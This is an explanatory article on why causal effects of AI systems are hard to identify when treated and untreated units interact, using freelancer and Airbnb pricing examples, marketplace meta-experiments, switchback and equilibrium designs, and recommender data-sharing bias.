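# Limits of causal inference when AI systems and their environments co-adapt

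## What it takes to say that an AI system caused something

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that deals with "what if" questions, such as how a drug affected the patients who took it or how a piece of software affected its users. Answering these questions requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can't observe the second outcome, so they usually estimate it from the results of an untreated group of similar people or firms.

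Comparing a treated group with an untreated one is harder when the treatment is an AI system. Many AI systems learn from the people they serve, and those people change their habits in response. Competitors, employers and customers adjust too, including some who never use the system. Co-adaptation is this process in which an AI system and its environment each change in response to the other. Because of it, the untreated group may be affected indirectly by the treatment, change during the study, or not exist because everyone has adopted the product.

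The standard vocabulary goes back to Jerzy Neyman's work on agricultural experiments in the 1920s, which Donald Rubin extended in the 1970s to studies without randomisation. A unit (a person, a firm or a market) has two potential outcomes, one with a treatment and one without, and the treatment's effect on that unit is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because a firm that bought a piece of software in March cannot also have gone without it. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) write in *Challenges in Statistics*, a survey of open problems, that this problem sets causal questions apart from prediction.

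Researchers can't observe the effect of an AI tool on a single firm, so they estimate average effects across many. Comparing firms that chose the tool with firms that did not can be misleading, because those that chose it may already have been richer or better run, a problem called confounding. Assigning the tool at random removes the link between which firms get it and how well they would have done anyway. With enough firms, the average outcome in the group with the tool then comes close to what the whole population would average with it, and the average in the other group comes close to what the population would average without it.

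That reasoning requires both groups to exist, and it requires the untreated units to have the same results they would have had if nobody had been treated. Random assignment produces two groups only where the researcher controls access, and it doesn't prevent spillover between them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists ways that trials of AI tools fail to meet these requirements: people in the control group use a model without permission, team-mates pass on what they learned from it, or the vendor updates the model halfway through. It sensibly proposes to randomise whole teams where team-mates interact, monitor compliance and pin the model version, but these remedies assume a study small enough for someone to police.

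This kind of problem would remain even with unlimited data, which makes it a problem of identification rather than sampling error. Sampling error is the gap between estimate and truth that arises because a study covers only some units, and it shrinks as the study grows. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) traces the term "identification" to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 separated the problems of finite samples from "the limits to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is subject". The paper defines a quantity as identifiable if it has the same value in every state of the world that fits the observations. So to show that an effect is not identified, it is enough to find two possible worlds that would produce identical data but in which the effect differs.

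### When one unit's treatment reaches another

The classical theory assumes no interference, meaning that a unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment. Barley plots separated by bare soil satisfy this assumption well enough, as do most patients in most drug trials. Vaccines are a long-known exception, because a vaccinated person also protects unvaccinated neighbours. Cinelli and colleagues write that such spillover is more often the rule in social settings. They list interference among their twelve open areas and conclude that the problem typically has no solution unless the researcher adds structure, since one experiment shows outcomes under only one pattern of treatment.

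With interference, a unit's outcome can depend on the full list of which units were treated. Among n units there are 2ⁿ such lists, so each unit has 2ⁿ potential outcomes instead of the two in classical theory. Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026), in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, arrange these in a table with one row per unit and one column per list. For 20 firms the table has 1,048,576 columns, and an experiment reveals one of them.

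With interference, a treatment also has more than one effect, and the two that matter most here are the direct effect and the total effect. The direct effect is the change in one unit's outcome when only that unit's treatment changes. The total effect is the difference in average outcomes between treating every unit and treating none. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) gives "global average treatment effect" and "total treatment effect" as current names for the latter. The average direct effect equals the total effect when there is no interference, but otherwise the two can differ in size and even in sign.

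A trial's direct effect also depends on the conditions under which the trial was run. *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (Hu, Li and Wager, 2021) defines the direct effect as an average over the treatments the other units happened to receive, and the indirect effect as the summed change in everyone else's outcomes when one unit's treatment changes. If each unit's treatment is decided by an independent coin toss, the two effects add up to the effect of very slightly raising everyone's chance of treatment. That sum comes closer to answering a policy question than the direct effect alone, but a slight rise from 50% is still very different from a change from treating no one to treating everyone.

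Karwa and colleagues divide the structure a researcher can add into three layers of assumptions. The researcher can restrict who affects whom, then how those people's treatments combine, then the shape of the response. If a firm responds only to its own treatment and those of ten neighbours, it has 2,048 potential outcomes, however large the economy. If, among the neighbours, only the number treated matters, 22 remain. These assumptions greatly reduce the number of potential outcomes, but one experiment cannot fully check them.

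Even with correct assumptions, estimating the total effect can require a large sample. If a coin toss decides whether each firm is treated, the chance that a firm and all ten of its neighbours are treated is 1 in 2,048, and those are the cases that show what full treatment looks like. Karwa and colleagues prove that the necessary sample can grow exponentially with the number of neighbours when the design ignores who is connected to whom. Designs built around the network need much smaller samples. In all these cases the problem is sampling error, which more data can reduce. The problem is worse when every firm is a neighbour of every other, as in a single market.

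### A worked example

Suppose freelancers on a job site can use an AI assistant to write their bids, and let the outcome be contracts won per quarter:

outcome = a + b × own adoption + g × share adopting + common shock

Own adoption is 1 for a freelancer who uses the assistant and 0 for one who does not. The share adopting ranges from 0 to 1. The common shock is anything that affects everyone in that quarter, such as a recession. Hu and colleagues discuss a closely related model from research on farmers buying insurance, in which a farmer's decision depends on whether he attended a training session and on the share of his friends who did. In that model, the direct and indirect effects are exactly the coefficients on these two variables.

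In an example with invented numbers, a = 10, b = +2 and g = −3, and there is no shock. b is positive because a well-written bid wins work that would otherwise go to plainer ones. g is negative because, as machine-written bids spread, clients lose a way to tell which bidders are serious and hire less.

| Share adopting | Non-adopters | Adopters | Gap | Average of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | none | none | 10 |
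| 25% | 9.25 | 11.25 | +2 | 9.75 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 10.5 | +2 | 9.5 |
| 75% | 7.75 | 9.75 | +2 | 9.25 |
| 100% | none | 9 | none | 9 |

At any level of adoption where some freelancers use the assistant and others don't, adopters are 2 contracts ahead. A perfect randomised trial at any of those levels would correctly find an effect of +2, because a freelancer who gives up the assistant while the others keep it loses about two contracts. But the average falls from 10 contracts when nobody has adopted to 9 when everyone has, because the total effect is b + g = −1. This difference isn't due to confounding or sample size. Each freelancer gains by adopting, whatever the others do, but all are worse off once everyone has adopted than when nobody had.

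Karwa and colleagues' general form has terms for own treatment, spillover and the interaction between them. The example sets the interaction to zero, which makes the problem easier than it is in reality. If the assistant's advantage shrank as it spread, the trial's result would depend on when someone ran it, and an early result of +2 would be a poor guide to the market at 90% adoption.

A similar pattern appeared in France, in a setting without AI. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) studied job placement assistance for young, educated job seekers in 235 labour markets. Each market was randomly assigned a proportion of eligible people to place in the programme (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), and the individuals were then chosen at random. After eight months, unemployed youths in the programme were significantly more likely to have found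 a stable job than those outside it. But the gains faded, and they seem to have come partly at the expense of eligible workers who got no help, particularly in weak labour markets. Net benefits were very small. In the terms of the example, b was positive, g was negative, and the two nearly cancelled.

The French design also best illustrates how to recover g. A non-adopter in a market with share S has the outcome a + g × S + shock. Comparing non-adopters in an untreated market with those in a half-treated one during the same quarter removes a and the shock, leaving half of g. This is a form of cluster randomisation, in which the researcher assigns treatment to whole groups of interacting units. It works because people mostly compete with others in the same town, and because random assignment keeps local shocks from lining up with the treated share. A single national or worldwide market doesn't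 allow this comparison because it has only one share and one shock per quarter, so comparisons within it recover only b.

At full adoption, even b cannot be identified. Every freelancer now has the outcome a + b + g + shock. Before the assistant existed, every freelancer had the outcome a + shock, with the shock from that earlier quarter. The change over time is therefore b + g plus the change in the shock. If the average fell from 10 contracts to 9, the assistant might have lowered everybody's count by 1 while demand held steady. It might instead have raised everybody's count by 2 while a recession lowered it by 3. Or it might have had no effect, and a mild downturn caused the whole drop. The site's database would be identical in all three cases, so by Basse and Bojinov's test the total effect is not identified.

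Econometricians face the same problem in studies of staggered adoption, where units start a treatment at different dates and the late starters serve as a comparison for the early ones. *Estimating Treatment Effects Under Bounded Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that if all units are eventually treated, the data do not identify untreated outcomes in the later periods. The usual response, according to *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (2023), is to drop every period after the last unit starts. This is sound for studying the early years, but it excludes the periods that matter to people asking what a technology did once everyone had it.

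### Four obstacles

The example provides terms for describing four obstacles to causal inference that recur, often together, when AI systems and their surroundings adapt to each other.

**Interference** means that g is not zero. The untreated group is then at a + g × S, but the comparison requires it to be at a. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human-AI Systems* (2026) measures the resulting error in a simulated platform with both human and AI accounts. The simulation runs three scenarios from the same starting state: nobody treated, everybody treated, and a mixed experiment in which the chance of treatment rises from 20% to 50% to 80%. The true total effect on the humans settles near 0.5, but the ordinary difference between treated and untreated accounts stays near zero. This is partly because of network spillover and partly because the AI accounts respond in the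 opposite direction and cancel out the humans' response. Only a simulation permits this check, because it requires running both the nobody-treated and everybody-treated scenarios from the same starting state.

Outside simulations, people tend to argue about which effect a trial has measured. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, examines the claim that social media cannot explain the decline in US teenagers' mental health because trials find only small benefits from quitting. In those trials one person quits, usually for a few weeks, while nearly all her friends stay. The hypothesis that social media does explain the decline is about mass adoption over years, which can affect even teenagers who never open an account: friends show them posts, distress spreads from person to person, abstainers miss out on social life, and institutions reorganise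 around the platforms. Felton does not endorse this hypothesis, but argues that a small b does not settle the size of b + g. Felton also suggests that trials randomising whole clusters could be useful for studying widespread access to generative AI.

**Performativity** means that a prediction or ranking changes the outcomes it is about. In the example, a is then no longer a fixed baseline. If the job site publishes a forecast of each freelancer's success and clients read it, they hire freelancers with low forecasts less often. Those freelancers' poor results then seem to confirm the forecasts, and nobody has a record of how the same people would have done with no forecast or a better one.

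A **feedback loop** exists when a system's outputs change the data that determine its later outputs. Here b and g change while the study is running. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, works through an example with two language models that draft emails. On routine requests both models give a usable draft 90% of the time, but the newer model's drafts are excellent far more often (80% against 10%). On difficult requests the newer model succeeds 70% of the time and the older one 30%. Each model serves 100 users over two rounds. Everyone starts with a routine request. Users who get an excellent draft return with a difficult request, those who get an adequate draft return with another routine one, and those who get an unusable draft leave. In the second round the older model therefore receives 80 routine and 10 difficult requests, while the newer one receives 10 routine and 80 difficult. Averaged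 over the two rounds, the older model's success rate is 86.65% and the newer one's is 81.1%. A company that ran this as a live A/B test and measured usable drafts would keep the older model, even though the newer one is at least as good on both kinds of request.

**Common adoption** (the bottom row of the table) means that most or all units use the same model or vendor, so few or no untreated units remain. It can also affect a study that appears to have an adequate control group, for example if half of that group has opened accounts without the researchers' knowledge.

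More data solves none of these problems. Under interference, a larger trial in one market only estimates b more precisely. Under performativity, every additional outcome still comes from a world in which the forecast was public. With common adoption, each new record repeats an equation we already have. In Li's setting, a benchmark that gives both models the same prompts and an A/B test that lets users choose their prompts converge on different quantities as samples grow, and either can be the right one depending on what the company wants to know. Longer conversations can even make the estimate less precise. In a simplified version of Li's model, the strength of the loop is how strongly users react to the AI model multiplied by how strongly the AI model reacts to users. The variance of the estimate falls with the number of turns when this product is below 1 and grows exponentially when it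 is above 1.

Cinelli and colleagues explain this using what they call replicates. A study of ten million users in one market has ten million observations of b, but only about one of spillover across the whole market. Hu and colleagues show that a coin-toss trial always allows an unbiased estimate of the indirect effect, but its precision depends on the pattern of interference. Where everybody affects everybody, a single trial provides only one realised share to learn from. Economists have known a version of this since 1993, when Charles Manski described the reflection problem. As *Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) summarises it, people's surroundings are partly the product of their own and their peers' choices, and may change with shocks that affect them all, so researchers cannot work out how people respond to those surroundings without some variation from outside.

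Measuring something different sometimes reveals an effect that a larger sample would not. *Learning Service Slowdown using Observational Data* (Xu and Mendelson, 2024) studies a dispatcher that sends each incoming job to the server with the shortest queue. When one server slows down, its queue starts to grow, the dispatcher sends it fewer jobs, and the queue shrinks back until it looks like the others. Xu and Mendelson call this adaptive information erasure. For a wide class of detection rules, the chance of finding the slow server from each server's own queue lengths goes to zero as the system gets busier. But counting how often each server would have received the next job does identify the slow one, with an error that falls exponentially in the number of samples. This case is relatively easy because the analyst knows the dispatcher's rule and only has to find which of a few dozen servers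 is slow, whereas people and markets do not publish their rules. Still, it is a reason to consider what else one could record before concluding that an effect can't be detected.

There is also no general method for dealing with interference. Cinelli and colleagues write that it differs from case to case, like the unhappy families in *Anna Karenina*, and that its form may change over time as people make and drop connections in response to the treatment being studied.

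### Three questions that are often merged

"AI caused this" can mean at least three things: that AI changed some aggregate, such as average pay or rent levels; that one particular system did; or that the system's objective did, meaning the quantity its behaviour is selected or optimised to increase. These claims need different counterfactuals, and the freelancer example shows how much the answers can differ.

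Suppose everyone on the job site uses an assistant, 40% of them vendor A's and 60% vendor B's, so that the average is 9. Suppose also that A trained its assistant to maximise the share of bids that clients open, and that training it to describe each freelancer's record accurately instead would have given its users the same private gain of 2 without affecting anyone else.

| Question | World to compare with | Average there | Effect |
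|---|---|---|---|
| Did AI change the aggregate? | No assistants, same quarter, same shocks | 10 | −1 |
| Did assistant A change it? | No assistant A, and its users switch to B | 9 | 0 |
| Did A's objective change it? | Assistant A with the same users, trained for accuracy | 10.2 | −1.2 |

Assistant A's effect is zero because, without A, its users would use B's product instead. A is therefore not what lawyers call a but-for cause of the decline, since the decline would have occurred without it. Yet A's objective lowers the market average by more than the whole technology does on net. The zero also rests on a guess about behaviour, because usage logs do not record what people would have done if A had never existed. If A's users had gone without an assistant, the average would have been 9.4 and A's effect −0.4.

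In this example, A's vendor could not settle the question of the objective with an A/B test. If some users got the version trained on opened bids and others got the version trained for accuracy, the test would find no difference, because both versions bring their users the same 2 contracts. The harm falls equally on everyone in the market, including both the test group and the control group. An outsider would have a harder task, because they would also have to infer what the system was optimised for from how it behaves.

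Explaining an outcome is also a different problem from forecasting one. Cinelli and colleagues observe that causal research has largely confined itself to the effects of causes, meaning what a given intervention will do. Questions about the causes of effects, such as why something happened or how much each of several causes contributed, have received far less attention despite wide interest in them. *The Probability of Causation* (2017), which deals with evidence in court, illustrates the difference with a headache. A large, well-run trial of aspirin is a good guide to what will happen if Ann takes one. If she has already taken one and her headache has gone, the trial is only indirect evidence of whether the aspirin cured it. Some headaches clear by themselves, and the trial shows how many people recovered in each group but not which of the aspirin takers would have recovered anyway.

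Claims about AI's effect on an aggregate are usually of this backward-looking kind. Rents have already risen, or hiring has already slowed, and someone wants to know how much of the change AI caused. These claims are harder to assess than Ann's case, because there was a trial of people like her. For the teenagers in Felton's paper, there is no comparison country that differs only in social media, and Felton thinks any precise division of the decline among its possible causes is full of methodological difficulty.

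## Price tests on Airbnb, where treated and untreated listings share customers

Suppose a holiday rental site has 1,000 listings and 1,000 guests, each of whom books one stay. The site gives half the hosts an algorithm that suggests prices, which makes a guest 1.2 times as likely to choose a given treated listing as a given untreated one. The treated listings then get 6 of every 11 bookings, or about 1.09 each, while the untreated listings get about 0.91 each, so the test shows a gain of 20%. But if the site gives the algorithm to every host, all the listings are equally attractive again and each averages one booking, as before.

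| Share of listings with the algorithm | Treated | Untreated | Gap | Average of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 1.00 | none | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.18 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.09 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.02 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | none | none | 1.00 |

The direct effect is positive at every level of adoption, but the total effect is zero. At 50% adoption, about 45 bookings have moved from the control listings to the treated ones, and the comparison counts each of them twice, once as a gain for the treated listings and once as a loss for the controls. *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, an economics paper on this problem, relates such estimates to the demand-theory concepts of substitution, where customers switch between sellers, and scale, where the whole market grows or shrinks. This example involves only substitution. A real algorithm might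 also attract guests who would otherwise have stayed at home, and then the total effect would be positive but smaller than the difference between treated and control listings.

A price test can even give the wrong sign for the effect on revenue. Say every listing charges $100 and gets one booking, and the site tries a price of $110 on half of them. Many guests move to the cheaper half, so treated listings average 0.85 bookings and controls 1.11. Revenue per listing is $93.50 in the treated group and $111 in the control group, so the higher price appears to reduce revenue. But if every listing charged $110, guests would have no cheaper half to move to. If bookings then fell only to 0.96 per listing, revenue per listing would rise from $100 to $105.60. Dhaouadi, Johari and colleagues (2023), in *Price Experimentation*, work out which price elasticities produce this reversal. They also show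 that, in their model, the symmetry between equal-sized groups makes it possible to remove the bias completely.

### Measuring the error

Blake and Coey found this problem at eBay in 2014. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference* (Holtz and Aral, 2020) describes the experiment, in which eBay emailed some customers and not others. Both groups were shopping for the same goods, so when an email led someone to win an auction, the loser could be a customer in the control group. According to later researchers, Blake and Coey's work and a 2015 study by Fradkin suggest that simple marketplace tests can estimate the total effect at up to twice its true size. Wang writes in *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace*, a post on an eBay site, that the company's tests typically assume no interference between customers.

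Blake and Coey worked out the bias after the fact. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on Airbnb that was designed to measure it. They call it a meta-experiment because it randomises the method of randomisation. The treatment was a change in the fee that Airbnb adds to the price a guest pays. For six days in March 2019, the fee was higher than usual for treated listings and lower than usual for controls.

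The researchers first needed groups of listings that compete for the same guests. They fed records of which listings people had viewed in the same search session to a model like those that learn the meanings of words from the words around them. The model placed each listing in a 16-dimensional space, with listings viewed by the same people close together. An algorithm then split the listings in two and kept splitting each group in two, and the researchers used the resulting clusters of up to 1,000 listings.

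This gave them about 2.6 million listings in nearly 8,000 clusters. In a random quarter of the clusters, they assigned each listing its fee separately, as in an ordinary A/B test. In the other three quarters, they gave every listing in a cluster the same fee, either high or low. The higher fee reduced bookings per listing by an estimated 0.345 under the ordinary method and 0.277 under the clustered method. The researchers multiplied all bookings by an undisclosed constant, so only the ratio of these numbers is meaningful. The difference is 19.76% of the ordinary estimate, give or take about 9 percentage points. Holtz and colleagues attribute it to guests who saw a mixture of fees and moved to the cheaper listings.

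The true bias is probably larger, because guests also compare listings in different clusters, which clustering can't correct for. Its exact size is also uncertain. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier working paper on the same experiment, estimated the share at 32.60%, which is outside the later version's margin of error. Even a third would be small compared with the error in an example from *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019), which draws on research on college tuition subsidies. A trial with a few students doesn't capture the fall in graduates' wages that would follow if everyone got the subsidy, so its estimate can be wrong by a factor of about ten.

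The bias should also depend on how scarce guests are. Where there are more guests than rooms, nearly everything gets booked, so a listing gains little from its neighbour's higher fee. Holtz and colleagues estimate a bias of 12% where rooms were relatively scarce and 29% where guests were relatively scarce. The difference fits the theory but is not statistically significant.

The experiment mostly captured how guests adapt. In the month before it, only about a fifth of hosts searched their own area at all, and about a fifth looked at a competitor's page. The experiment also lasted only six days, which gave hosts little time to notice the new fees and change their prices. If hosts would adjust their prices over several months, the total effect of a permanent fee change could differ from both of the experiment's estimates.

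The working paper *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* describes a second meta-experiment, on a proposed update to the algorithm that suggests prices to Airbnb hosts. The point estimate was that interference accounted for 54.16% of the ordinary test's result, but this was not statistically significant, and the experiment could have detected only an extremely severe bias. The best evidence from Airbnb therefore concerns a fee, which is simpler than an algorithm, and the size of the bias for the pricing algorithm remains unknown.

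### Cluster randomisation and its cost

Cluster randomisation works if customers compare listings within a cluster but not across clusters. Suppose the 1,000 listings in the opening example are split evenly between two towns, each with 500 guests who never consider the other town. If the site treats every listing in one town and none in the other, both towns average one booking per listing, and the test correctly shows no effect. If half the guests instead consider both towns, the treated town gets the 250 guests who consider only that town and 273 of the 500 who compare. It then averages 1.05 bookings per listing against 0.95 in the other town, a false gain half as large as in the ordinary test.

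Holtz and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, clustering never increases the bias, even with badly drawn clusters. The proof requires that the treatment push all treated listings in the same direction and that all spillovers have the same sign. A higher fee plausibly meets these conditions. But as they point out, a pricing algorithm raises demand for some sellers and lowers it for others, so the result doesn't apply to it.

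Randomising by cluster reduces precision. In Wager and Xu's example, a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries has an effective sample size of at most 100 if it randomises by country. The Airbnb experiment lost less precision because it had thousands of clusters. Its clustered part had three times as many listings as the ordinary part, but almost the same standard error (0.012 against 0.013). This implies that a clustered test needs between two and three times as many listings for the same precision. With larger clusters, fewer guests would compare listings from different clusters, but there would be fewer clusters to randomise.

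Another design, two-sided randomisation, randomly assigns both guests and hosts to treatment or control and applies the treatment only when a treated guest views a treated host's listing. It loses little precision, but it can't test a tool that sets prices, because the host has the tool whichever guest is looking.

### Alternating the treatment over time

In a switchback experiment, the platform divides time into periods, such as hours or days, and decides at random before each one whether all listings or none get the treatment. Treated and untreated listings therefore never compete for a guest at the same time. In the notation of the freelancer example, the share adopting is 0 in some periods and 1 in others, so the average difference between the two kinds of period is b + g, the total effect.

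This requires that the treatment in one period does not affect later periods. The assumption is reasonable in markets that clear quickly, such as taxi apps, where customers want a car within minutes. Holtz and colleagues think it fails on Airbnb, where guests often return to the site over days or weeks before they book. A guest who sees a high fee on Monday might book on Tuesday, when the fee is low. Monday loses a booking and Tuesday gains one, so the comparison counts the move twice, as it did when guests moved between listings.

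Precision is also a problem, because it depends on the number of periods, not the number of users. Wager and Xu give the example of a ride-hailing company that compares a rainy day with a sunny one. The weather affects everyone's demand, so its effect on profit per driver doesn't shrink as the company grows, and it can easily exceed the effect of a small price change. The company needs either many days or large price changes, and large changes for everybody are expensive.

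Longer periods would reduce carryover and give people more time to adapt, but leave fewer periods to compare. If hosts take three months to learn how to use a pricing tool, a switchback that alternates every day measures how the market reacts while hosts are still learning. Alternating every six months would give them time to learn, but would produce only two observations a year.

### Small price changes around an equilibrium

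Wager and Xu propose a method that avoids both separate clusters and separate periods. Their main example is a platform that pays freelancers for each job and wants to know how many more of them a higher rate would attract. Applied to drivers who earn $20 a trip, it works like this:

1. The platform tosses a coin for each driver and offers either slightly more or slightly less than usual, say $20.10 or $19.90.
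2. It compares how many drivers in the two groups choose to work. The raises and cuts roughly cancel, so the total number of drivers, and with it the amount of work for each, hardly changes. The comparison therefore shows how drivers respond when only their own pay changes.
3. It adjusts this response for the extra competition that a raise for everyone would cause.

For the last step, the platform needs to know how the work available per driver depends on the ratio of customers to drivers. Suppose a 1% rise in expected earnings makes a driver 1% more likely to work, and each 1% increase in the number of drivers reduces the work per driver by 0.5%. If everyone gets a 1% raise and the number of drivers rises by s%, expected earnings rise by only (1 − 0.5s)%. The number of drivers rises by the same percentage, so s = 1 − 0.5s, which gives s ≈ 0.67. An ordinary A/B test would have predicted a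 1% rise in the number of drivers. In general, the platform divides the individual response by 1 + R, where R is the product of the two elasticities (1 × 0.5 here).

The method doesn't require knowing what individual drivers want, but it relies on strong assumptions about the market. The platform must understand its own matching process well enough to predict the work per driver. The market must be large, drivers must decide based on their expected earnings, and they must affect one another only through the total number working. Under these conditions, the platform can calculate the interference caused by that total without having to change it. If drivers also discussed pay with each other and went on strike, the calculation would be wrong.

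Even when all the assumptions hold, the experiment identifies only the effect of a marginal change from the current price. If two platforms both pay drivers $20, a 1% raise for everyone might bring in 0.67% more drivers on each. That response could continue up to $30 on one platform, while on the other everyone in town who owns a car is already driving at $22. Payments between $19.90 and $20.10 would produce the same data on both, so those data can't identify the effect of paying $30. Randomizing payments over a wider range would cover more of the curve, but the method treats the response as a straight line over that range, and this approximation gets worse as the range grows.

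The platform can change its rate a little in the profitable direction and then measure the slope again. In one of Wager and Xu's simulations, the payment starts at 30 and quickly settles near the best value, about 17. This procedure is guaranteed to find the best payment only if profit has a single peak. With it, the platform can learn what happens at a price far from the current one only by moving the whole market there.

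An AI tool poses a further problem, because a host either has it or doesn't. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Xu and Wager, 2025) extends the approach to such treatments by combining an ordinary randomised trial with small random changes to the fees that buyers and sellers pay. The trial gives the direct effect, and the fee changes show how supply, demand and outcomes respond to prices. Suppose treating a few more people raises demand by 0.6% at the old price, and each 1% rise in price closes a 2% gap between demand and supply. The price must then rise by 0.3%. Multiplying this rise by the effect of price on outcomes gives the indirect effect.

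This calculation assumes that prices balance supply and demand and that people affect one another only through prices. Munro and colleagues then add the direct and indirect effects, but, as in Hu and colleagues' work, the sum only approximates the effect of treating everyone.

Researchers can learn more about treatment effects in a market that runs on a published rule. *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets* (Munro, 2025) studies auctions and matching systems in which participants gain nothing by misreporting what they want and a cutoff decides who gets what. A researcher can re-run such a system on reweighted data from a single market and recalculate the cutoffs, without fitting a full model of how people choose. In Munro's application, spillovers reduce the treatment's effect. Airbnb has no such rule to re-run, because its guests choose for themselves.

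### Advertisers who adapt to the auction

Search advertising runs on a rule, but advertisers change their bids when the rule changes. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, study the system that places adverts on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. For each search, a statistical model estimates how likely the user is to click on each advert. The system multiplies this estimate by the advertiser's bid to score the advert, and gives the best positions to the adverts with the highest scores. When a user clicks on an advert, the advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position.

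Microsoft can easily test a new scoring model on a random group of users, but doing the same with advertisers is harder because several of them compete in every auction. Bottou and colleagues think that controlling for both users and advertisers at once is probably impossible. If only a few users see the new version, advertisers have little reason to change their bids, so the test doesn't capture how they would adjust after a full launch.

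They borrow a method from physics. They imagine that Microsoft changes the scoring model so slowly that the advertisers are always in equilibrium, meaning none of them could do better with a different bid. Then they calculate how a tiny change would shift that equilibrium.

The calculation starts with what a click is worth to each advertiser. Microsoft can't randomise the bids, because advertisers expect to pay according to their bids, but it can randomise its own click estimates. An advert's score is its bid multiplied by its click estimate, so changing the estimate has the same effect on which adverts appear as changing the bid. The resulting data show how many more clicks a slightly higher bid would bring and how much more it would cost. If raising a bid by one cent brings 10 more clicks and costs $20 more, and the advertiser has chosen not to raise it, a click is worth about $2 to them.

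With these values, each advertiser's best bid depends on the scoring model and on everyone else's bids. Solving the resulting equations together, one per advertiser, shows how all the bids would move after a tiny change to the model. The effect on revenue is the change with bids fixed plus the change due to the new bids. For example, a new scoring model might bring in $5,000 more a day at the old bids and then lose $7,000 a day as advertisers lower them, but a test on users alone would find only the gain.

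Like Wager and Xu's method, this works only for small changes, and even then it can't fully account for every advertiser. Bottou and colleagues can't estimate a value for advertisers whose bids are too low for their adverts to appear, or predict which new advertisers would join. For advertisers with extremely high bids, they can estimate only a minimum value. When an advertiser can't find a profitable bid, the equations no longer determine what it will do. Bottou and colleagues also doubt that advertisers know their expected clicks and costs as well as the model assumes, though they think the most active ones have probably found good bids by trial and error.

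The paper's tests on Bing data are more limited than this proposal. One uses 12 million search result pages to estimate how the auction would have performed with different settings, assuming that users and advertisers did not react. Bottou and colleagues say that the full programme, with several groups adapting at once, had not yet been carried out. That programme would have to include users, who learn to ignore adverts if too many are irrelevant, and the click model, which learns from data it helped to produce.

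## Recommender systems that learn from the experiments run on them

A recommender system chooses which videos, products or posts to show each person, usually by predicting how that person will respond. It learns to predict this from records of how people responded to earlier recommendations. In a typical A/B test of two recommenders, each serves a different group of users, and both keep learning from new data while the test runs. If both learn from the same pool of data, one group's responses change what the other group sees. The groups then interfere with each other even if their members never meet or compete for anything.

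Suppose a video site tests a cautious recommender, which shows only videos that have already done well, against an exploratory one, which also tries out new videos. The exploratory one shows its users many videos they don't like before it finds a new series that people love. The records go into a database that both recommenders use, so the next day the cautious one shows the series too. Its users get the series without the bad videos, so the cautious recommender wins the test. But if the site then uses the cautious recommender for everyone, it no longer tries out new videos and stops finding hits.

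*A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (Jeunen, 2023) demonstrates this with a simulation. Over two million rounds, several methods choose among 11 items with click rates between 5% and 15%, and have to find the best items by trying them. When all the methods learn from everyone's data, the greedy ones, which always show the item with the best record so far, do much better than two that explore more. When each method learns only from its own data, one of those two, Thompson sampling, comes first, and the other rises from last to second. Only the ranking from separate data predicts what would happen if a company launched one method for all its users.

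Jeunen describes the simulation as too simple to represent a real platform, and real variants often differ less in how much they explore than the simulated ones did. Jeunen doesn't claim that published results are wrong, and notes that nobody had established how large the error usually is.

Stopping both models from retraining during the test doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Many recommenders describe users and items with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise past behaviour. If the embeddings keep updating on everybody's data, each model's inputs still depend on what the other group does. According to Jeunen, companies still have good reasons to pool data: a single log is simpler to run, modern models need a lot of data, and a business often cares more about improving a metric than about measuring the improvement exactly.

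*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a field experiment on a large working recommender in which treated users engaged more with recently published content. Their activity also trained the control group's algorithm. The resulting error, called symbiosis bias, varies in direction. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) defines a similar error as the gap between a partial test's result and the total effect. It argues that a partial test typically favours the existing algorithm. In Jeunen's simulation, however, pooling data favours methods that explore little. A company therefore can't correct its results by a standard amount.

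### Separating the training data

The most direct remedy is to train each model only on data from its own users. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) studies this design, along with cluster randomisation and a design that divides the items as well as the users. The paper relies mainly on theory and simulation. Splitting the data also changes what the company is testing. If a tenth of users get the new model, it learns from a tenth of the data and may perform worse than it would after a full launch.

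*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) proposes using all the data but changing how much each record counts. In its example, a platform predicts how likely a user is to finish each video and how long they will watch, then ranks videos by a weighted sum of the two. The treatment puts more weight on viewing time, so it shows more long videos. The pooled data contain more long videos than the old formula would produce and fewer than the new one would, which can distort the predictions for both groups.

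Suppose that out of every 100 recommendations, the control group gets 80 short videos and 20 long ones, and the treatment group gets 60 and 40. With equal groups, 200 pooled records include 140 short videos and 60 long ones. To correct the mix when training the treatment model, the platform weights each record by the probability that it came from the treatment group, divided by that group's share of users, which is 0.5. The weight is (60/140)/0.5, or about 0.86, for a short video and (40/60)/0.5, or about 1.33, for a long one. The 140 short records now count as 120 and the 60 long ones as 80. This restores the treatment group's 60:40 mix while using twice as many records as splitting the data by group would.

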